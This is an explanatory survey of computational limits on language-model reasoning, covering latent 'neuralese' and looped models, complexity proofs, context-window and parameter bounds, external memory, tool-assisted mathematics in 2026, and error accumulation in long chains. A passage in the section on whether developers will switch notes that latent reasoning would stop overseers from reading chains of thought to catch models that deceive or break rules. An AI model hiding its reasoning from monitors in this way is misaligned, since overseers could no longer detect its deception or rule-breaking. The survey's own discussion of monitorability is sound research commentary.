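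Nobody knows how much of that vector is worth passing on. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a summary of the debate, mentions the possibility that tokens already capture the distinctions that matter, in which case models lose little by writing out their reasoning. It also gives the opposite intuition, that units developed to represent the sounds of human speech are unlikely to be the best medium for a machine that can use large vectors.

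### Passing vectors from one step to the next

Researchers at Meta built an early language model of this kind, called Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), in December 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question as usual, and the top layer produces a vector for the last position.
2. Instead of converting this vector into a token, the software uses it as the input for the next position. It goes through all the layers and comes out as a new vector.
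3. After some number of these steps, the model goes back to producing tokens and writes its answer.

The researchers adapted GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and compared the adapted model, Coconut, with a version that had learned to write a chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, Coconut almost always did better, though both scored 98.8% on one test of logical reasoning.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the typical length of these latent chains at only around 10 tokens. A latent step can carry far more information than a written token, but a written chain of tens of thousands of tokens allows far more steps.

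It's also unclear what Coconut does with its vectors. One idea is that a vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once, so the model explores them in parallel. Researchers had found patterns in the vectors that looked like such a search. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports the same patterns in control models that lacked the vector feedback or the special training, and the patterns didn't always affect the models' behaviour.

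Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer is a more direct test of the argument in *AI 2027*, because it passes more information between steps while still writing a token at each one. It combines that token with the top layer's vector and feeds the result into the bottom layer. The token controls how much of each number in the vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

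Wang and colleagues point out that sending a whole vector instead of one token doesn't make the sequence of steps any longer, so any improvement has to come from the extra information. In models with a billion parameters, the improvement was about what a standard transformer would gain from 50% more training data. That is useful, but modest given how much more information a vector can hold than a token. Larger models might benefit more.

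If vectors can replace some of the writing, chains of thought should also get shorter. They did on some tests, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, notes that the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. A later design, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), gives the next token access to the outputs of individual parts of the layers as well as the final vector.

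### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, does more computation before it writes each token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from 2026. Each token's vector goes through the full stack of 22 layers twice. The model therefore needs as much computation and as large a key-value cache as an ordinary 44-layer model, but it stores the parameters of only 22 layers.

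Looping lets a result from a late layer go back to the early layers without first becoming a token, though it doesn't widen the channel between tokens. In the example above, a second loop would give the model another 96 layers in which to use the 7.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), took this much further with a model of 3.5 billion parameters. Two initial layers turn the text into vectors. A block of four layers then updates a second set of vectors, which starts out random, and the user chooses how many times this block repeats. The block receives the initial layers' output in every loop, so that information about the text isn't lost. Two final layers produce the next token. The model stores only eight layers, but with 32 loops the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

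The number of loops varied at random during training, so the same model can run with few loops or many. These are its scores in percent on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives 25%:

| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
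| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 0% with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the scoring enforced the answer format. The model also wrote a chain of thought in these tests, so the loops supplemented its written reasoning rather than replacing it.

Comparing against scores with one loop exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had learned to rely on many loops. Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. After 180 billion tokens of training, the ordinary model scored about 2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 9% to 10%. But training the looped model took much more computation, close to what an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would need.

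They also list results for such a model, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 trained on the same number of tokens as the final looped model. It scored lower than the looped model on GSM8K, at 27% to 32%, but much higher on MMLU, at 59%. The comparison is weak evidence because the two models learned from different data. It does fit experiments from 2025, described by Raschka, in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much information a model could store.

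*SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and others, is a fairer comparison. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice and adjusted the rest of the model so that computation per token, total parameters and cache size closely matched an ordinary model's. In models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text by 6.8% to 18%. The advantage was largest on code. This is good evidence that a second loop is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that 32 loops would be.

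### Proofs about loops and chains

A looped model can take far fewer steps than a chain of thought because each loop updates the vectors at every position at once. In the A5 word problem, for example, a chain of thought needs about a million tokens for a million instructions, while a looped model can combine the instructions in pairs and finish in about 20 rounds.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove a general version of this. They represent a computation as a diagram of small operations, with arrows from each operation to those that use its result. A chain of thought can carry out the computation with about one token per operation. A looped model or a model like Coconut needs only about one step per operation on the longest path through the diagram, because it can do the others in parallel.

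They also prove, under a common assumption, that latent reasoning can solve more problems than a chain of thought when both are short. The class TCᵏ is like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ steps, latent reasoning solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a chain of thought with as many tokens solves only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Researchers generally assume that these two classes differ.

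This proof uses the fact that a token can carry little information. Suppose n is 1,000 and the model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can test them all in parallel by checking whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit reads the answer from it. A larger vocabulary increases the number of chains, but that number stays polynomial in n as long as the length of the chain grows only as log n. A latent model can produce far too many different vectors for a circuit to test this way.

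These theorems allow the vectors to get much longer as the input grows, and they allow a different model for each input length. They also count steps rather than operations. In the A5 example, 20 rounds over a million positions take about 20 million updates, while the chain takes a million tokens. Xu and Sato defend counting steps because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when a model writes one token at a time, whereas a loop makes better use of them. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect latent reasoning to produce answers faster, but not necessarily with less computation.

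Chains of thought have a different advantage when the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Random sampling can help estimate how many solutions a problem has when there are too many to count. Xu and Sato prove that sampled chains can give reliable estimates for some problems where latent reasoning without randomness can't feasibly produce an exact count. The advantage comes from the randomness, so the proof doesn't cover a latent model that also receives random numbers.

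*13 Arguments* calls latent reasoning "strictly more powerful" in the limit, since a model that can reason in vectors could still write whenever that works better. The claim is right in that latent reasoning can take fewer steps, but if there is no limit on steps, it doesn't let a model solve more problems. Each loop of latent reasoning is a finite calculation on numbers with finitely many bits, so a Turing machine can carry it out. If a fixed model runs a polynomial number of loops, the whole calculation takes polynomial time. Written chains of polynomial length can already solve every problem in P, so latent reasoning with polynomially many loops can't solve any additional problems.

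### Why latent reasoning is expensive to train

Developers can train an ordinary transformer on all the tokens of a text at once. The text already exists, so the input at every position is available from the start, and each layer can process all positions in parallel. If each input also includes the top layer's vector from the previous position, the model has to process the positions one at a time. A text of 1,000 tokens then needs 1,000 passes in sequence, which leaves much of a large cluster of chips idle.

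Coconut's developers largely avoided this problem by starting from a trained transformer and converting it with further training. Wang and colleagues instead used an approximation. The model first processes the whole text normally. The software then shifts all the final vectors one position to the right, combines them with the tokens and runs every position again in parallel.

Two or three such passes replaced a thousand sequential ones. Most of the training used a single pass, with extra passes only towards the end. Models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. When 3% of the training batches used three passes, the model stayed stable through at least 30 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues can't fully explain why three passes are enough.

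Looped models can still train on all positions in parallel, but every loop adds computation. Geiping and colleagues avoided some of this computation by calculating the parameter changes from only the last eight loops, however many the model had run. Each training step also takes longer. Companies rarely train a model for more than about six months, according to *13 Arguments*, so a much deeper model would get fewer steps. Larger batches of text can make up for this only to a point.

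These drawbacks matter less in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its own text one token at a time anyway. Initial training once took about 100 times as much computation as later stages, but *13 Arguments* cites xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 as a sign that the two were becoming equal. If that continues, sequential training will be less of an obstacle.

### Whether developers will switch

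The main argument for switching away from written reasoning is efficiency. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly refines a fixed set of vectors instead of producing them one after another. It reached its answers faster than models that wrote out their reasoning or produced latent steps in sequence. Companies that sell millions of answers have a clear incentive to use a faster method.

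However, people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, and developers have no comparable collection of useful vectors to train on. Models must also ultimately produce text and code, so if they reasoned in a very different medium, they would have to translate the results. A company's engineers can also read a chain of thought to find out why a model failed or to detect misuse.

Safety is the most disputed consideration. Developers read chains of thought to catch models that are deceiving them or breaking rules, and they could no longer do this if the reasoning moved into vectors. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would keep using written reasoning for long if latent models turned out to be much more capable. It reaches no overall verdict, partly because no latent model had worked at large scale when it was published. *SMELT* and *Full-bandwidth Transformer* have since weakened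 that objection, but the evidence covers only two loops in the first and a billion parameters in the second.

Written reasoning may become less important even without a clean switch away from it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

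### What leading models do

On 1 September 2026, The Information published the first report that a leading model might use such a technique, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. OpenAI was about to release Astra. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that the model uses recurrent depth.

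Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model loops, but his statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Shortly after the release, Raschka wrote that looping was highly likely but noted that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it.

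Even if the report is correct, Astra is far from the latent reasoning in *AI 2027*. *13 Arguments* counts a model as reasoning in text if its computation passes through something people can read at least once every 10,000 major sequential operations, such as matrix multiplications. One of the deepest open models of 2025 does about 470 per token. If GPT-4 is similar, Astra does at most about a thousand. Astra also still writes a chain of thought.

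Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Some people have suspected that Anthropic's Claude Mythos also uses looping, but *OpenMythos Teardown*, which describes an outside attempt to reconstruct the model, labels all its claims about the architecture as speculation. The day after the Astra report, Linch (2026) wrote in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that no publicly available model was known to use neuralese. That still appears to be true in early December 2026, if neuralese means long reasoning in vectors and not a few extra loops.

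### The ARC-AGI cost curves

In 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that benchmark results already showed the limits of written reasoning. The commenter cited ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which a solver must work out a puzzle's rule from a few examples. On the first test, the commenter found that the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 lay on a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the cost per task. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro did the same on the second test.

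The commenter conjectured that chain-of-thought models would be impractical for large codebases and novel ideas because they can't consider enough information at once, and that latent reasoning with a large memory would fix this. One version of the proposal feeds the output of every layer back into the model at the next token. For a GPT-3-class model, that would pass on about 19 million bits per token instead of 16.6.

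ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, had also concluded in 2025 that reasoning models shared common limitations and that AI still needed new ideas. But a straight line on such a graph means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor, as Ord found for mathematics, and doesn't show a ceiling. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the tests, treats logarithmic returns as a known feature of using more computation to answer a question. Such a line could also appear if the puzzles differed widely in how much searching they required, so it doesn't show that the narrowness of text is the cause.

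Later results also count against the conjecture. According to Raschka, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The 2025 curves covered only the first two tests, so this result doesn't extend them, but it shows that one model's poor score may be of little use in predicting the next model's. Looping may have contributed to Astra's score, though Raschka attributes most of the improvement to better training methods and data. The conjecture called for long reasoning in vectors with a large memory, and Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth allows for little of that.

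## Whether a finite context window and parameter count set a bound

The proofs that transformers can solve problems of any length all let some resource grow with the problem. A deployed model's parameters, precision and context window are fixed, so there is provably an absolute bound on what it can compute.

### The finite-state argument

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, and the software always picks the most probable token. The next token then depends only on the text in the window, so the model is a finite automaton whose states are the texts that fit in the window. If the software stops when the window is full, the model writes at most a million tokens. If the software drops the oldest token to make room for each new one, the model can keep writing, but there are only 100,000^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, different texts that can fill the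 window. Eventually one of them recurs, and from then on the model repeats the same sequence of tokens forever.

Picking tokens at random avoids the exact loop but adds no states. The key-value cache doesn't add any either, because the software can recompute it from the text.

At 16.6 bits per token, a full window holds 16.6 million bits, or about 2 megabytes, which gives the model about 2^16,600,000 states. With that many states, the model will never be forced into a loop in practice. If it had written 100 tokens per second since the Big Bang, the number of tokens would have 20 digits, while the number of states has five million.

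The small memory matters much sooner. For example, if the model reads two files of 17 million bits each, one after the other, it cannot always tell whether they are identical. There are 2^17,000,000 possible first files but only 2^16,600,000 states, so at least two different first files leave the model in the same state. If the second file matches one of those two, the model gives the same answer whichever it read first, and in one case that answer is wrong.

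Cui and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that summarise older text whenever the window fills up, as coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can. The whole system can solve only problems that a finite automaton can. It therefore cannot compare two texts, recognise palindromes or check the sum of two binary numbers if the inputs may have any length.

The same argument applies to a laptop. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) notes that a Turing machine with a limited tape is also a finite automaton, so anyone who takes memory limits this strictly has to deny that any real computer can solve these problems. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^128,000,000,000 states, and we still say it can add. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a language model finite-state if it has only finitely many probability distributions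 for the next token, and says such models are not sufficient for human language. Every chatbot is finite-state by that definition, but the textbook's objection concerns sentences of unlimited length, which people don't write.

Still, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has almost 8,000 times as much as a model with a million-token window. It can also overwrite that memory, so it can run for years in the same space. A model using an ordinary chain of thought keeps every intermediate result in the window, even those it no longer needs, so it runs out of room after a million tokens.

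Qiao and colleagues looked for a bound that would remain even with an unlimited window and exact arithmetic. They prove that if someone changes one token in a text of n tokens, other than the last one, the output of a transformer with L layers changes by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the model. This shrinks to zero as the text grows. But changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer, so no fixed transformer can do arithmetic at every length and always prefer the right token by some fixed margin.

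The formula gives no useful limit for a deep model. With 96 layers and a million tokens, (ln n)^95 / n is about 10^102, and it falls below 1 only for texts of more than about 10^264 tokens. Qiao and colleagues also leave layer normalisation out of their formula for a layer, and Merrill and Sabharwal used layer normalisation to undo this kind of dilution.

### Erasing the working

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) gave a transformer a way to reuse its context window. The model can write three special markers, which open a side calculation, separate its working from its result, and close it. When the closing marker appears, the software deletes the working and the markers and leaves only the result. Side calculations can be nested, like function calls in a program.

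Suppose the model has to decide whether some choice of true and false for ten variables makes a formula true. It tries "true" for the first variable, works through what follows, erases everything except the verdict, and then tries "false". An ordinary chain keeps every branch, so in the worst case its length doubles with each extra variable. With erasing, the text has to hold only the current branch. In a harder version, where the formula must hold for both values of some variables, erasing cut the longest text for ten variables from 151,661 tokens to 649.

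Small transformers that learned to erase solved all the ten-variable formulas in the simpler version, while those with an ordinary chain got 50% right, no better than guessing. A model with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens also solved 97% of five-by-five Einstein's puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Yang and colleagues generated the training texts by running a suitable algorithm for each puzzle, so the results don't show that a general-purpose model would learn by itself what is safe to delete.

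A transformer of fixed size can provably run a computation that takes T steps and uses S cells of memory by generating roughly T tokens while keeping at most roughly S of them in its context window at once. This works because the result of one side calculation can start another. The model writes out the current state of the computation, erases the steps that led to it, and continues from there.

With erasing, the window limits how much text a model can hold at one time but no longer limits how many steps it can take. The model must still generate the same number of tokens, and it remains a finite automaton unless it can store text outside the window. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's erasing with external storage.

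### Memory outside the window

In 2023, Dale Schuurmans argued that a language model with unchanged parameters becomes a universal computer once it can read from and write to an external memory. According to Cui and colleagues, his experiments showed a real model carrying out each single-step operation of a universal programming language, though he didn't prove how a transformer does it.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a simple queue to get around the finite context window. Software keeps a string of symbols that can be far longer than the window and gives the model only the beginning. If the string is A B C D and the rule for A B is "write E", the model writes E, and the software adds it to the end and deletes the A, leaving B C D E. The model then gets B C. Logicians have known since the 1960s that machines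 of this type, called Lag systems, can run any program with the right rules. The researchers found a prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a Lag system that can run any program.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) did the same with Meta's Llama 4 and a system of 1,857 rules. The model sees only two symbols at a time, and with random choice switched off it always responds to the same pair in the same way. The researchers could therefore check all 1,857 cases, which cover every step of every possible computation. In all but 14 cases, the model writes one symbol, so the string stays the same length. In those 14 it writes two, which lets the memory grow.

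Cui and colleagues compare what a fixed model can do under different ways of handling text that doesn't fit in the window:

| What the software does with the text | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Summarises it | At most what a finite automaton can |
| Keeps it in a queue and adds one token per step | What a Turing machine can with a tape about as long as the input |
| Keeps it in a queue and adds one or two tokens per step | Anything a Turing machine can |
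| Lets the model read and write a memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

The context window therefore sets no absolute bound on a model with outside storage, though the size of the storage does. Cui and colleagues add that if the outside software can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model does, so a proof about the model has to restrict the software to simple operations such as moving text around.

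Universality also requires very little of the model. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained models with random parameters, after training separate networks to translate the symbols into suitable inputs and back. The model only has to behave like a table with 1,857 entries, while someone else supplies the program. They conclude that language models fail tests because the right prompt hasn't been found, not because of an inherent computational limit. They are right that expressivity isn't the obstacle for a model with a queue. But finding the right prompt may amount to writing the program oneself, and running it this way would take a separate call to the model for every step.

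Qiao and colleagues tested a more practical arrangement on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. One call to the model chose the next operation, the software copied out that operation and its two numbers, another call computed the result, and the software wrote it back into the expression. The software did no arithmetic. For expressions with 30 operations, this raised the accuracy of three open models by 18 to 35 percentage points over answering in a single chain of thought. On short expressions it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, since every extra call can introduce an error.

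The improvement probably comes from the models making fewer mistakes when each call contains only a short, simple task. It can't be due to extra memory, because an expression with 30 operations fits easily into any of these models' context windows.

### What fits in the parameters

An external memory that starts empty adds nothing to the model's initial knowledge. That knowledge has to be stored in the parameters, so their number limits how much of it there can be, and no chain of thought can raise that limit.

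At 16 bits each, the parameters of a GPT-3-class model take up 2.8 trillion bits, so there are at most 2^2,800,000,000,000 such models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token texts, and 2^1,000,000,000,000,000 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to each of them. Almost all of these assignments therefore can't be produced by any such model, however long it writes before it answers. For two-token texts there are only 2^10,000,000,000 assignments, which is below the limit on the number of models, so this argument doesn't rule any of them out.

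This is a limit in principle, and it doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture, but it applies to every program of the same size, and the assignments it rules out are almost all tables with no pattern. Mathematicians call data incompressible if it has no description shorter than itself. Most data of a given length is like this, since there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. If someone generates more random digits than a model's parameters could encode, the model can't reproduce them all from a short prompt.

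Facts such as birth dates can be compressed only so far, because nobody can derive them from other facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts of this kind to measure how many a model can hold. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

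The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on how often it sees each fact in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear 1,000 times and 1 bit for those that appear 100 times. In 2025, Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits by separating what a model has memorised from what it has learned to generalise. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then start to generalise.

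*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. It estimates that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Kimi K3 is larger than that, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but the estimate is a long extrapolation because the largest model in the experiments had half a billion. As Wikidata contains only some of the world's public facts, the paper recommends letting models look facts up instead.

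Storage limits computation much less, because a short program can run for a long time. Given enough time, a program of a few lines can print any number of digits of π. The universal Turing machine behind Lewandowski and colleagues' rules has 15 states and two symbols, so its rule table has 30 entries. Each entry takes about six bits, so the table takes about 180. At 2 bits per parameter, about 90 parameters could store the rule table of a machine that can run any program.

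Expertise takes up far more room than that. A mathematician has to know thousands of earlier results and have some sense of which method suits a problem. The storage experiments measured only isolated facts, so they don't show how many parameters such skills need. A model too small to hold them might still find the answer by searching, but it would use many more tokens.

### Mathematics with tools and teams

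In 2026, AI systems with files, code and proof checkers solved problems that took far more text than fits in one context window. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the best-known case. The problem is whether, under the equations of fluid flow, motion that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed. OpenAI's system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

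About 10,000 agents running on one unreleased model worked on the problem at the same time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. A team of nearly 100 agents had already taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids, and OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the others. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

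The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, about 13 million per agent. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the model's context window, but if it held a million tokens, the average agent wrote enough to fill it 13 times. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they didn't share most of their working with each other.

The computation for the Navier–Stokes problem was expensive but affordable for a big company. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the cost at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026), a software developer, calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on this and other problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

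The system wasn't strictly a fixed model, because OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof also relies heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The remaining task was to make the outside force smooth.

Other results needed far fewer resources. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten open problems, using about $2,000 of tokens in total. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that in October the company published 722 papers, in 372 groups, after giving a model about 4,000 problems. Most of these results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*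 (2026). They are better evidence about a single model than the Navier–Stokes proof is, because they didn't involve a large team or much human guidance.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is the clearest example of work too long to fit in a context window. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November as 17 million lines of Lean code. At ten tokens per line, that would fill a million-token window 170 times. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge produced it with Claude over months of repeated, expert-guided work, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, using several independent checking programs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

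A model doesn't have to fit such a proof in its context window all at once. Once Lean has checked a lemma, later steps can use its one-line statement without its proof, much as PENCIL keeps a result and deletes the intermediate steps. The Lean files serve as the outside memory, and the checker catches mistakes that would otherwise carry into later steps.

These results show that a model can do work longer than its context window, at least when it has tools. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning in text alone, because the Navier–Stokes agents could also run code, and nobody has reported how much the code contributed.

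The successes also don't test any worst-case theorem, since each problem is a single statement of fixed length. The failures are just as hard to interpret. About 3,600 of the problems OpenAI tried in October produced no published result. Some may have no proof, and others may need more tokens, different training or a second attempt.

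## Whether errors stop long chains of thought from working

A model with enough memory and tokens can still fail because it makes mistakes. If each step of a chain goes wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, then all T steps succeed with probability

(1 − e)^T.

At one error per 10,000 steps, a chain of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 50,000 steps has a 0.7% chance. If e is the error rate per step, the chance drops to one half after about 0.69/e steps, or 6,900 in this example. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps a model can take before reaching that point.

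Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further with this formula, arguing in talks from 2023 onwards that models that write one token at a time are doomed and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He took e to be the probability that a token puts every correct answer permanently out of reach. On that assumption, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, however small e is.

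The usual reply is that models can notice and repair their mistakes. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple saw this happen when they checked the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning about puzzles (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). On moderately hard puzzles, the model mostly tried wrong solutions first and found correct ones later. On the hardest puzzles, it often stuck with an early wrong solution and never recovered.

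If a model makes one mistake every 10,000 steps and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, one unrepaired mistake remains per million steps. A chain of 10,000 steps then succeeds 99% of the time. But a chain of a million steps succeeds only 37% of the time, so a fixed rate of repair only delays the decline. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, the model must leave a tenth as many mistakes unrepaired per step.

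The rate of unrepaired errors per token can be very low, because many tokens could be swapped for others without changing the answer. A model that gets the right answer half the time after 50,000 tokens averages at most about one error that makes the answer wrong per 72,000 tokens.

### How success falls with length

If errors occur at a constant rate, the success rate should fall by the same factor with each item added to a problem. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found roughly this pattern in five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. The models had to add numbers, check whether brackets matched, find the parity of a string of bits, or report the number at a given place in a list. The largest problems had 500 items.

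For addition, success shrank by about 3.7% with each extra number in the smallest model and by about 0.3% in the largest. Laber and colleagues summarise this as a decay scale, the number of extra items it takes for success to fall to 37% of its starting value, ignoring correct guesses. The scale rose from 26 numbers to 364, growing roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters lengthened it by about 60%. Larger models could solve longer problems, but with diminishing returns, and they didn't consistently need fewer tokens for a correct answer.

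These failures probably don't come from a limit on expressivity. Success also fell with length for parity and number lookup, which are both BAPO-easy and so shouldn't need long chains. But Laber and colleagues tested only one family of models, from early 2025. They also assumed an exponential decline and didn't compare it with a steeper one, so their good fit doesn't show a constant error rate.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, compared a constant error rate with one that rises steadily with the number of steps, using GPT-4o's results on 5,000 puzzles about rearranging lists. The constant rate explained 71% of the variation in accuracy, and the rising rate explained 89%. In their fitted model, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. This gives a 35% chance of success for 30 steps, close to the 34% they measured, while a constant 2% would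 give 55%.

The longer puzzles also tended to have more items to rearrange, so each step may have been harder from the start. That would look much like an error rate that rises during the chain. Guo and colleagues found similar limits on tasks where they varied the length separately, so harder steps are less likely to be the whole explanation.

The decline can also be abrupt. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied agents that have to track a changing situation. In some settings, one more step usually made little difference, but near a critical point it caused a collapse.

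### Apple's puzzles

The best-known report of a collapse is from Apple, where Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and in Blocks World, the player restacks blocks.

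"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, versions of the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves.

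As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but close to the point of collapse the chains got shorter, most clearly in o3-mini. Even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the shorter chains reflect an inherent limit on reasoning, but this is doubtful because the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The models may have learned to stop early on long tasks, and different training could change that.

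Critics argued that the experiment partly measured how much a model can write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, says that a good test must "distinguish reasoning from typing". At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 discs takes 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. The comment also says that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents if the boat holds only three people.

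In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs and River Crossing with six or more pairs. They argue that their main result survives:

- With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of tokens.
- Most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.
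- DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the software always picked the most probable token, so random choice of tokens wasn't the cause. At eight discs, random choice even helped, raising accuracy from almost zero to 18%.
- Providing the algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, so the result wasn't peculiar to a famous puzzle whose solution the models may have memorised.

The early mistakes are good evidence against the objection about output length. They also show that it is too simple to assume a constant error rate. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of roughly 1 in 40. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12.

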